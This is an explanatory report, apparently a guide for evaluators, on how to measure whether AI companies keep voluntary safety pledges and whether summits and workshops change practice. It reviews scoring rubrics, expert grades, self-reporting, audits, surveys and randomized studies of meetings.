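The researchers collected what each company had published about itself up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. Two of them separately scored each company 1 or 0 on every indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each score. When they disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled the score. The team ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so that each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish.

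| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
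| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 (83%) and Apple last with four (13%). Apple, however, had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the others had at least 15. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 did better than those that signed in September (69% against 45%), perhaps because the more careful companies signed first.

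All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them market those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models, so they earned the point mostly for granting access. An evaluator would still need to find out how often the institute used that access.

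The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, because it counts Palantir in two ways. The scorers did not consider Palantir a developer of frontier models, and in the detailed tables they gave it all three points by default. That brings the total for all companies to 11 out of 48 points, or 22.9%. But the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, which brings the total to 8 out of 48, or 17%. It would be better to leave Palantir out, since the promise did not apply to it, which would give 8 out of 45, or 18%.

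### What a point is worth

Palantir was not the only company to earn points for promises that did not apply. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to label, but each received all four points for labelling. Together with Palantir's three, these account for 35 of the 256 points that the scorers awarded, or about one in seven. Without them, the average falls only from 53% to 50%:

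(256 − 35) ÷ (480 − 35) = 221 ÷ 445 ≈ 50%

Some companies' scores change much more. Palantir's score falls from 47% in the detailed table to 30%, because half of its points were for things it did not do. Anthropic's falls from 80% to 77%, which puts it level with Google.

A company's score could be too low if it published little, because the researchers gave a zero for any promise on which they found too little published evidence, whether the company had broken the promise or kept it without saying so. Yet only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it earned no point for them because it had not shown that they covered the right risks. It also sells a service for detecting insider threats, but it earned no point for protecting against them because it had not clearly said that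 it protects its own AI systems in the same way.

Missing evidence matters most for security, where companies have a good reason not to publish details that could help a thief. Anthropic was the only company that had documented a programme for detecting insider threats to its models. Of the 15 companies other than Palantir, 14 had provided no adequate evidence either way, so the share with such a programme could be anywhere from 7% (one in 15) to 100%. An evaluator could publish that range, or count "no" and "unknown" separately, instead of scoring both as zero.

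Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for helpful steps even when its other conduct worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Rewarding individual steps is easier to do consistently than judging everything a company does that affects children, but the point is therefore not evidence that children are safer overall.

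The strictness of the scoring also varied. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, listed the languages its model supports and earned the point for reporting the model's limitations. OpenAI described several safety problems with its o1 model but earned no point, because the scorers wanted a comprehensive account. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but the scorers decided it covered only what AI can do, not its nature, limitations or effects.

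The total also depends on how the promises are weighted. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outsiders have two, so full marks on public reporting add more than three times as much to a company's score as full marks on rewards for outsiders. If each of the eight promises counts equally, the average company scores 49%, and Microsoft overtakes Google for third place.

The scope of the promises is also ambiguous. The version that companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then released. A company that never built such a model could argue that it had no obligations, but the researchers scored every company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what each company must do and what evidence would be enough. They also suggest fitting promises to each company's role, as the White House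 did in 2024 when it gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks in a pledge against sexual images made without consent.

### How often the scorers agreed

The two scorers gave the same initial answer in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But two people who answered at random would also agree about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

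κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more than chance. Suppose each scorer awarded a point in about 53% of cases, the same share as in the final scores. By chance, they would both award a point in 0.53 × 0.53 = 28% of cases and both refuse one in 0.47 × 0.47 = 22%. Chance agreement is therefore about 50%, and:

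κ = (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The two scorers disagreed 117 times, whereas random scoring would have produced about 239 disagreements, so their agreement is better described as moderate. The estimate depends little on the assumption that both were equally generous. If one had awarded 63% of the points and the other 43%, kappa would be 0.53.

The 117 disagreements average about seven per company. Only three points separate OpenAI in first place from Microsoft in fourth, so the order of the leading companies could easily depend on how the team settled a few disputed cases. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for such cases to explain.

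The final scores are probably more reliable than the initial ones, because the team discussed every disagreement and refined its criteria along the way. However, a discussion among colleagues can't show whether a different team would reach the same answers. Two new people could test this by applying the finished criteria to a sample of, say, 100 cases. Calculating kappa separately for each promise would also help. If scorers agreed about rewards for outsiders but not about "advancing privacy", the wording of the privacy promise would probably be the problem. Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with their reasons, so others can do this work without starting from scratch.

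### Grades from an expert panel

Experts can consider contradictions that a yes-or-no rubric misses. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a panel of seven researchers and governance specialists grades nine companies. The institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI, but the panel decides the grades.

Staff at the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. They used company documents, press reports, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Each reviewer then graded the companies in areas that matched their expertise, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

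| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
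| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its table gives a C, which is consistent with how it rounds the other scores down. Rounding exaggerates small differences. xAI got an F for a score only 0.05 below a D−, and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04.

Meta's case shows how a panel differs from a rubric. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but lowered the grade because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it, and had suppressed dissent in other cases. Under the rules Wang and colleagues used, the policy could still have earned its point.

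The drawback of this flexibility is that outsiders cannot check how far the reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. They cannot calculate an agreement statistic such as kappa, or tell whether a C reflects seven similar opinions or a split between Bs and Ds. The institute could publish the grades without names, or at least the spread of grades for each area.

Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after the winter 2025 edition, and xAI from a D to an F. In the meantime, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel. xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. To separate these effects from real changes in practice, the institute could ask the panel to regrade the old evidence with the new indicators.

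An evaluator of a summit needs to be especially careful with the overall grade, because some of its indicators reward companies for signing the Seoul commitments, signing the European Union's code of practice, or answering the institute's own survey. Four companies had no safety framework, but reviewers raised their grades slightly for having signed relevant commitments. Using these grades to test whether signing improves safety would therefore partly measure the signing itself. The risk assessment grade is more suitable, because reviewers base it on tests that companies have carried out, not on promises.

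A rubric built around voluntary pledges may also suit some countries better than others. Chinese companies make fewer such pledges and respond more to laws, draft rules and government standards. The institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area, though the summary can't show how closely a company follows those rules in private.

### Asking companies to report on themselves

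Companies know much more about their own practices than outsiders do, so another approach is to ask them all the same questions. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process does this. Its 2023 code of conduct lists 11 actions for AI developers, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on them. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a voluntary questionnaire on how organisations follow the code.

The first version of the framework had 39 questions in seven sections. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that 24 organisations had answered by late November 2025, in reports of nine to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, another ten also gave details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Several marked questions as "not applicable". The White House scoring gave companies points for promises that did not apply to them. The "not applicable"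 option avoids this, but companies decide for themselves which questions to skip.

The reports are hard to compare, partly because companies wrote them for different readers. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Some had written for regulators, others for business customers or the public. Some rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new information from different departments. Many said that writing the report had helped those departments coordinate. If so, the questionnaire may have had a small effect on practice even where nobody outside the organisation read the answers.

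The OECD publishes the answers without assessing them. Its summary found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks (OECD, 2025). Wang and colleagues also relied on what companies had written about themselves, but gave them an average of only 35% for red-teaming. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two groups of companies were different and the OECD described the practices that companies reported, while Wang and colleagues also took into account practices for which they could find no evidence.

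Scoring the answers might make companies less willing to give them. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting of companies, officials and academics, some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from taking part, and that audits might work better outside the scheme. The concern is reasonable for a voluntary questionnaire, but leaving the answers unscored limits what they can prove. If a company can expect the same treatment whether its answer is thorough or evasive, an evaluator should use the answer to decide what to check, not as evidence that the company kept its promise.

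On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version with a simpler structure. It has different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and also covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had already promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). Those that reported by 1 September will be included in the next review. Anyone can do a simple test of compliance by comparing the list of organisations that promised with the reports on the OECD's website.

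The number of reports is a poor measure of progress in AI safety, however. The first 19 organisations to report included a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the pilot questionnaire for the second version took about three to four hours to complete, so a company could take part without changing anything else. The questions have also changed, so an evaluator who finds a fuller answer in 2026 than in 2025 will have to check whether the difference comes from better practice or a better question.

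### Journalists and auditors

Journalists can ask about a particular promise and publish a refusal to answer. A year after the first White House signing, *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found progress on red-teaming, labelling and safety research, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Their own findings were broadly similar, although they found little evidence of red-teaming among the companies that signed later.

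A company's replies to a journalist are still its own account. Reporters add more when they find people who contradict that account, as Politico did in April 2024 when it reported that three companies had not given the British institute access to their models before release. A rubric that excludes press reports would miss such evidence. But journalists choose their subjects for news value, so a company nobody has written about may have kept its promises or may have attracted less attention. An evaluator can use press reports to correct individual scores, but should search for them the same way for every company.

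Audits have an advantage over all of these methods because auditors can see records that a company won't publish. On the protection of model weights, for example, Wang and colleagues gave zero to companies that disclosed nothing, while the Future of Life Institute left the subject out because companies rarely disclose enough to compare them. An auditor could inspect the access logs and publish a short conclusion without revealing anything useful to a thief.

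There have been few such audits so far. The institute's reviewers found in June 2026 that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay some outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish. Some of this may have changed, since Anthropic gave the METR team its wider access in October. Illinois has also passed SB 315, a law that requires independent audits.

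How much an audit report can show depends on what the company allowed the auditor to examine. If a company hires an auditor to confirm that it followed its own policy, and that policy requires very little, a clean report is not very informative. Evaluators should therefore read the audit's scope before its conclusion.

### Ranking indicators by how close they come to practice

Companies can earn the same number of points for very different things, so it helps to sort indicators by how much they show about what companies do in practice. The indicators below are listed from weakest to strongest evidence.

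| Indicator | Question | How a company could pass without becoming much safer |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | Has the company published a policy on severe risks? | Nobody follows the policy |
| The policy names thresholds | Does it state which test result would lead to which action? | The threshold is vague, or the company raises it when a model comes close |
| Tests took place | Did the company test each flagship model before release? | The tests were easy, or managers ignored the results |
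| A release changed | When a result crossed a threshold, did the company delay, alter or withhold the model? | The model was late for other reasons |
| An outsider confirmed it | Has an independent body checked the records? | The company chose the auditor and a narrow question |

The AI Safety Index has examples of most of these. Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework. Their thresholds were rarely numerical, and reviewers found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a release decision. Reviewers also criticised four companies for weakening their pledges to pause development. Several companies had documented their tests, but a model tested "before release" may already be in use inside the company. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, so any danger to its own systems would have come before their work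 was complete.

There is much less evidence about changed releases. None of the 30 White House indicators or the 37 in the Index measures whether a company delayed or altered a model because of a test. The closest White House indicator covered the power of trust and safety teams. Google earned that point because its team takes part in reviews before product launches, but a company can earn it without its team ever having stopped a launch. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos from the public is a much clearer case of a changed release.

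The evaluator needs to know how many models crossed a threshold and what the company did with each. Counting delays is not enough, because a company whose models are safe has no reason to delay them. Suppose Fernhill, the invented company, tests four models, and two cross its threshold for helping hackers. If it fixes one and releases the other unchanged, it has acted on half of the warnings. A competitor whose four models all stay below the same threshold had no warnings to act on, so its result is "not applicable" rather than zero. The evaluator should also check that the competitor's tests were thorough enough to find a problem.

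Confirmation by an outsider differs a little from the other four, because an outsider can confirm any of them. Confirming that a policy exists adds almost nothing, since anyone can read the policy. The most valuable evidence would be an independent account of a release that changed, including the test result, the date and the names of those who made the decision.

For this reason an evaluator should not add the five answers together. Suppose Fernhill has a policy, clear thresholds and complete tests, but ignored its one serious warning and has never let an outsider check its records. Its competitor has no published policy or thresholds, but it tests every model, withheld one after a bad result and let a government institute check its records. Both would score three out of five. Someone interested in whether companies write policies would prefer Fernhill, but someone worried about the next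 dangerous model should probably prefer the competitor.

### A company report six months after signing

Wang and colleagues suggest that about six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did about each part of it and whether they would have acted differently without it. For the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026, the report would be due at the end of March 2027.

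None of the seven sections of the Hiroshima questionnaire covers what a company would have done without the code. If asked, a company could give an answer biased in either direction. To please the government that arranged the pledge, it may credit the pledge with work that was already under way. Or it may claim that it had planned everything in advance, to avoid admitting that it would have released models without proper tests.

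Dated evidence would make the answer more credible. For each action, the company could state when staff first proposed it, when managers approved the money, when work began and what changed after the signing. Suppose Fernhill reports that outside testers examined two of its models. Its January budget included money to test one, and in a July memo, two months after the pledge, staff asked for money to test the other "to meet our summit commitment". The first test would probably have happened anyway, but the second is a plausible effect of the pledge. The company could show the memo to an auditor without publishing it.

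The report should also list every pledge that each action is supposed to fulfil. Anthropic has a public page that matches its actions to its commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts all include some form of risk assessment, so a company can cite a single test under all three. Without such a list, three evaluators could each count that test as a success for a different forum.

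## Measuring what a meeting does to the people who attend

Many forums produce no promises to score. A private workshop or a round of unofficial talks may end without any text, and can then affect practice only if attendees learned something, made a useful contact or changed their minds. Asking them is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. A few studies offer better evidence because who attended or who met whom was random.

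### Following up attendees

Organisers should settle the questions before the meeting and survey attendees twice. Attendees complete the first survey, on current practice, as they arrive. It might ask how many days outside testers had with their company's last model, or which officials they have spoken to in the past six months. Before leaving, each attendee writes down one or two things they plan to do differently. A second survey, six to 12 months later, repeats the questions about practice and asks which of those plans they carried out.

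The second survey should also ask for a named decision, because "Was the workshop valuable?" is too easy to answer with a polite yes. Four questions would be enough:

- What is one decision that you or your organisation made differently because of the workshop?
- When did you make it, and which document records it?
- What would you have decided otherwise?
- Who knows about the decision but did not attend?

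The last answer gives the evaluator someone to check with. Suppose the head of safety at Fernhill, the invented AI company, says that a conversation at the workshop led the company to add a test for hacking skills. The evaluator can ask the engineer who runs the tests which ones Fernhill added that year and why, without mentioning the workshop. If she describes the same test and dates it to the month after the workshop, the company probably did make that decision. She may not know where her manager got the idea, so the evaluator would need to trace the decision in more detail before crediting the workshop. Organisers of confidential meetings should ask attendees for permission before contacting their colleagues.

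### How survey answers mislead

People who gained something from a meeting have more reason to answer a survey about it. Those who answer may misremember, since a year later it is hard to say whether an idea came from a workshop, a report or a colleague. Some will rate the meeting generously out of courtesy, especially if they hope for another invitation. Attendees may also overstate their own influence. An adviser who briefed a minister before a decision can easily believe the briefing settled it, without knowing that five other people briefed the minister that week.

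These biases can add up. Suppose ten of the 100 attendees at a hypothetical workshop changed a decision because of it. Nine of those ten answer the follow-up survey, but only 21 of the other 90 do, so the overall response rate is 30%. Three of the 21 report a change that did not happen or that had another cause.

| Attendees | Number | Replied | Reported a changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a decision because of the workshop | 10 | 9 | 9 |
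| Did not | 90 | 21 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 12 |

The organisers could truthfully report that 40% of respondents (12 out of 30) said they had changed a decision, although only 10% of all attendees had. Most of the error comes from who replied, since the survey would have given 30% even if every answer had been accurate.

Checking the 12 claims with colleagues might remove the three false ones, but it wouldn't show what the other 70 attendees did. If none of them changed a decision, the true share of attendees who did is 9%, and if all of them did, it is 79%. The evaluator could narrow this range more by choosing 20 of the 70 at random and telephoning until every one has answered than by sending another mass email. If nine or more of the 70 had changed a decision, the chance that none of them would be among the 20 is only about 4%. So if none of the 20 had changed a decision, the total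 number of attendees who did is probably between nine and 17.

Surveys can also understate a meeting's effect. The official who made the most important change may be too busy to reply, or may now think an idea from the meeting was their own.

### A conference survey with a comparison group

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and one of its causes is reducing risks from AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports conferences around the world called EAGx. It surveys attendees about what they gained, both after each event and six months later, and treats the number of new connections per dollar as a key measure of success.

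Fodor and Tidmarsh, who were on the organising committee of the 2023 conference in Melbourne, tried a stricter method. They gave attendees and non-attendees the same survey around the time of the conference and again about six months later. The questions covered recent behaviour and current views, such as how many people in the movement the respondent knew well enough to ask a favour, and how high a priority AI risk should be. None of them mentioned the conference. About 42% of those who answered the first survey dropped out, despite several reminders and the offer of a $50 donation to charity, leaving 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees who completed both.

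The comparison used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees:

effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (others after − others before)

Of 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a statistically significant effect. Attendees gave 43 Australian dollars more than before and non-attendees gave 1,263 less, so the conference appeared to raise donations by $1,306 per person. Fodor and Tidmarsh did not believe this result, because some people donate once a year, near the end of the Australian tax year in June, and only the first survey's six-month window included June. The non-attendees also included more large donors. Leaving out three of those donors reduced the effect to $341, which was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. An evaluator who compared companies' safety spending at different times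 of year could likewise mistake a seasonal change for a forum's effect.

The other results are evidence against large effects on most attendees, but the study could easily have missed small ones. In the online discussion of the results, one reader calculated that a study of this size would have only about a 23% chance of detecting a modest effect, equivalent to one respondent in five moving up a level on a scale. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 people in each group.

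A member of the team that runs the events replied that much of the events' value probably comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator. The survey was poorly suited to finding such people. If one attendee in 50 makes a major career change, a random sample of 38 has a 46% chance of including none of them. A survey could also miss the one official on whom a policy workshop's whole effect depends, so organisers should look for rare cases as well as measuring averages. They should check those cases carefully, because an organiser who looks only for success stories will usually find some.

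### How ideas pass from unofficial talks to officials

Participants in unofficial, or Track 2, talks usually can't change policy themselves. Their changed minds matter only if the ideas reach someone in government, which specialists call *transfer*. These talks have a longer history in peacemaking than in AI, so the work on peace dialogues is a useful guide. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2013), from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, describes early stages of transfer. Participants are first socialised, meaning they get used to each other's ways of thinking. They then filter what they heard, turning other people's ideas into proposals their own side could accept.

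The United States Institute of Peace's *Report on Dialogue Projects and Transfer* explains that relatively few comparative evaluations had examined effects beyond the participants. In 2015 the institute therefore commissioned a study of all the dialogue projects it had supported with grants. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023) examined transfer during the wars in Yemen and Syria and described both successful cases and obstacles.

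Transfer is hard to track partly because each person sees only one step. Suppose 20 experts attend a dialogue on AI, and ten of them each brief a different official on a proposal discussed there. Four of the officials remember the proposal six months later, and one puts it into a policy paper. A survey of the experts could count ten cases of influence, while a search of policy papers would find one. The evaluator should report how many officials were briefed, how many remembered the proposal and how many used it, to show where it was lost. If the experts never briefed anyone, the organisers need participants with better access to government. If the officials listened but did nothing, the proposal may have been impractical or badly timed.

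Organisers can start from existing questions. Paffenholz includes an interview guide, and Allen, Badr and colleagues include an evaluation survey in a Princeton University report on Middle East dialogues. But no standard test will suit every dialogue. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, end their review of the evidence with a model of which forms of dialogue might be useful in which circumstances and with which participants. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* notes that funders, facilitators and others often want to measure different things, and proposes taking a series of snapshots as a dialogue develops. These snapshots can help improve a dialogue while it is under way, but they cannot show what the officials would have done without it.

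### The conference that a hurricane stopped

In August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start. The programme was already complete, so researchers knew who would have presented which paper. Because the cancellation was unrelated to the quality of the papers, they had a rare chance to separate the effect of a conference from the qualities of the people who attend.

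To measure that effect, de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, assembled data on 29,142 papers from the 2009–2012 programmes of this meeting and a similar one in the Midwest that took place every year. They tested whether papers from the cancelled meeting did worse than those from earlier years, after allowing for any change at the Midwest meeting.

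Cancelling the conference reduced a paper's chance of being cited at least once by about three percentage points after two years and by five to six points after four. Only 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited after four years, so holding the conference would have raised that share to about 20%. The result is fairly robust but depends somewhat on the method. In one comparison of closely matched papers, the two-year effect was not significant until de Leon and McQuillin adjusted for how often each author's papers were usually cited.

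*Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin) used the same cancellation to study 17,467 academics. The cancellation made them 16% less likely to write a paper with another person on the programme, and the missing partnerships were with people at other institutions. The researchers ignored working papers from the first year and journal articles from roughly the first two, to avoid counting work that had begun before the conference. A survey after six months would have been much too early to find these partnerships. The cancellation did not reduce the academics' total output, adjusted for quality, so the meeting seems to affect whom they work with more than how much they produce.

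Policy forums can also help strangers to start working together, and these studies suggest that a few days may be enough. But effects on decisions about AI models are harder to measure than effects on citations, because those decisions are few and often secret. Studying a meeting cancelled at the last minute also misses any effect of preparing for it, because the preparation has already happened. The political scientists had already written their papers, just as AI companies had published safety policies for the Bletchley summit before it opened.

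### Chance encounters among medical researchers

Organisers can create a similar comparison without cancelling anything if they randomly assign attendees to rooms. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues did this with 402 people at a Harvard event on medical imaging in early 2012 (*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*). The event ran on three evenings, with four rooms each evening and 28 to 43 people in each room. Participants spent 90 minutes talking and looking at each other's posters. People had to attend to apply for the grants on offer, and each application needed at least two people.

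Two researchers who had been in the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 112%. The absolute effect was small, with the chance rising from 0.16% to 0.28%. A room of 35 people contains 595 possible pairs, so an extra 0.12 percentage points means less than one additional partnership per room. An organiser could accurately advertise a "75% increase in collaboration" even though most participants would have left without a new partner.

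The longer-term results were mixed. In *Engineering serendipity* (2020), Lane, Ganguli and colleagues followed the researchers' publications for six years. Among pairs who had shared information at the event, those with some overlapping interests wrote an estimated 1.2 more papers together. Those from the same field wrote fewer together and cited each other less, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors. Staff from rival AI companies might react the same way, so an organiser could try seating them with government testers or academics, who share some of their interests without competing with them.

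The grant deadline, about five weeks after the event, may also have helped, because it gave participants an immediate reason to find a partner. People at a policy workshop often have nothing specific to do together afterwards, so a workshop may have a smaller effect than the Harvard event did.

### Choosing attendees at random

Random seating lets an evaluator measure the effect of meeting one person rather than another. To measure the effect of the whole event, the evaluator needs to compare people who could attend with similar people who could not.

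In *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023) studied 95 early-career medical researchers. They rated all the applicants for a five-day workshop on forming research teams, removed the least suitable and divided the rest at random between the workshop and a comparison group. Those who attended were very positive about it, so feedback forms alone would have made the workshop look like a success. But over the following 21 months, the number of people with whom they published papers grew about as much as in the comparison group.

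The workshop group did report submitting more grant proposals than the comparison group, but 40 people did not say how many they had submitted, and the main analysis counted each missing answer as zero. If more of the missing answers came from the comparison group, counting them as zero would create or exaggerate a benefit. Both groups started near the maximum score for willingness to collaborate, so that score had little room to rise.

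#### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

The closest of these studies to an AI policy forum took place at a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session where an instructor presented research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. The other 937 attended the convention but were not invited to the session.

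Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Comparing them with everyone else would have been misleading, because younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend and might have adopted new policies anyway. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and then adjusted for attendance:

effect of attending = difference in adoption ÷ difference in attendance

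Invited municipalities were about four percentage points more likely to use reminder letters 15 to 24 months later. Invitations raised attendance by about 37 percentage points, since almost no uninvited mayors attended. Dividing 0.038 by 0.37 gives an effect of about ten percentage points for mayors who attended because they were invited. For comparison, 32% of uninvited municipalities used the letters. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. The calculation also assumes that invitations had no effect on mayors who stayed away, which may not be quite right because Hjort and colleagues later emailed those mayors a link to a summary, though few opened it.

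The follow-up avoided several of the usual survey biases. The interviewers did not know which mayors had received invitations. They spoke to finance officials as well as mayors, and the estimated effect was about the same for both, although each estimate was less certain on its own. They also asked about an online purchasing system that the session had not covered. Mayors who wanted to please the researchers might have claimed to use that too, but there was no effect on those answers.

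This is encouraging evidence that a short meeting can change policy. But reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor can introduce them without persuading a legislature. An AI company's chief executive may be similarly free to add a test, but much less free to delay a profitable model. The session also had one clear recommendation backed by evidence. A two-day discussion of AI governance in general gives participants less to adopt and evaluators less to measure.

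### Designs that an organiser could use

*Random invitation* suits a workshop with more qualified applicants than places. The organisers reserve seats for speakers and anyone else the meeting needs, then draw the remaining places by lot among applicants they consider equally suitable. They follow up everyone in the draw, using those who didn't get a place as the comparison group. If several people apply from the same company, the draw should admit or exclude them together. Otherwise those who attend may pass on what they learn to colleagues in the comparison group, and this *spillover* would make the workshop look less effective than it is.

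Most workshops are too small for one random draw for places to give a precise estimate of their effect. Suppose 60 people from different organisations apply for 30 places, and about a third of organisations would adopt some practice anyway. The margin of error on the difference in adoption between organisations that got a place and those that didn't would be about 24 percentage points in either direction, more than twice the estimated effect on the Brazilian mayors. Combining the results of ten such workshops would reduce the margin to about eight points. Organisers who run a regular series could therefore learn a lot by allocating places randomly and asking the same questions each time.

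Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest a version for large conferences that selects at random among about 60 borderline applicants. The conference gives up little by doing this, but a reader objected in the online discussion that borderline applicants may respond differently from the strongest ones. The same reader pointed out that people who miss an event that others attend may feel rejected and become less involved. The comparison would then overstate the benefit of attending, because nobody would feel left out if there were no conference.

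A *waiting list* reduces this problem, because everyone eventually gets a place. The organisers run the same workshop twice, six months apart, and draw lots for who goes first. Just before the second workshop, they compare the two groups. The design cannot measure effects beyond six months, since by then both groups have attended. People on the list might also postpone a decision until their turn comes, which would make the first workshop look more effective than it was.

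Random seating can test whether sharing a table leads to later contact, without excluding anyone from the meeting. At a workshop for 30 people, the organisers could draw lots for six tables of five, which puts 60 of the 435 possible pairs at the same table. A year later, they ask each person which of the others they have contacted about work. If 10% of pairs would have been in touch anyway and sharing a table raises this to 30%, about 18 of the 60 pairs should be in touch instead of six. One sociable guest could account for several of those pairs, so the evaluator should not treat them as independent. The evaluator can instead use a computer to redraw the seating plan thousands of times and see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference.

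Random seating will probably be the easiest of these designs for the hosts of a diplomatic meeting to accept, because they can't choose which ministers to invite by lottery. An evaluator can use it to test whether sitting together at dinner led an official and a company's head of safety to stay in touch. To learn whether their contact changed how the company tests its models, the evaluator still has to ask them to name a decision it changed and check their answer with someone who wasn't at the dinner.

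## Comparing those who signed with those who did not

Organisers can allocate places at a forum by lottery, but they don't choose at random which companies or governments sign a pledge. An evaluator has to compare those that chose to sign with those that chose not to, and the two groups may have differed before anyone signed. For example, the first companies to accept the 2023 White House commitments scored well above later signatories, but they may already have been more careful before they signed.

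Selection can also make a pledge look less effective than it is. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) gives the example of doctors who let people choose whether to take a new drug. Sick people take it and healthy people don't, so those who took it may be in worse health even if the drug works. Similarly, a company may sign a safety pledge because an accident has damaged its reputation. Unless evaluators know why companies signed, they can't tell whether a simple comparison overstates or understates the pledge's effect.

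### High compliance with easy promises

Researchers who study treaties have argued about this problem for three decades. By the mid-1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists had found that governments keep most of their treaty promises, even though other governments rarely punish them for breaking one. They concluded that advice, money and better reporting improve compliance more than punishment does.

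*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that governments usually comply with treaties, but argues that this doesn't show the treaties changed what they did. Its example is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and 15 in a district that has cut none. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which promises to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

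Downs and colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose ten AI companies promise to have their models tested by outsiders, and eight of them would have done so anyway. If all ten comply, the promise would look like ten successes, but it could have changed the behaviour of only two.

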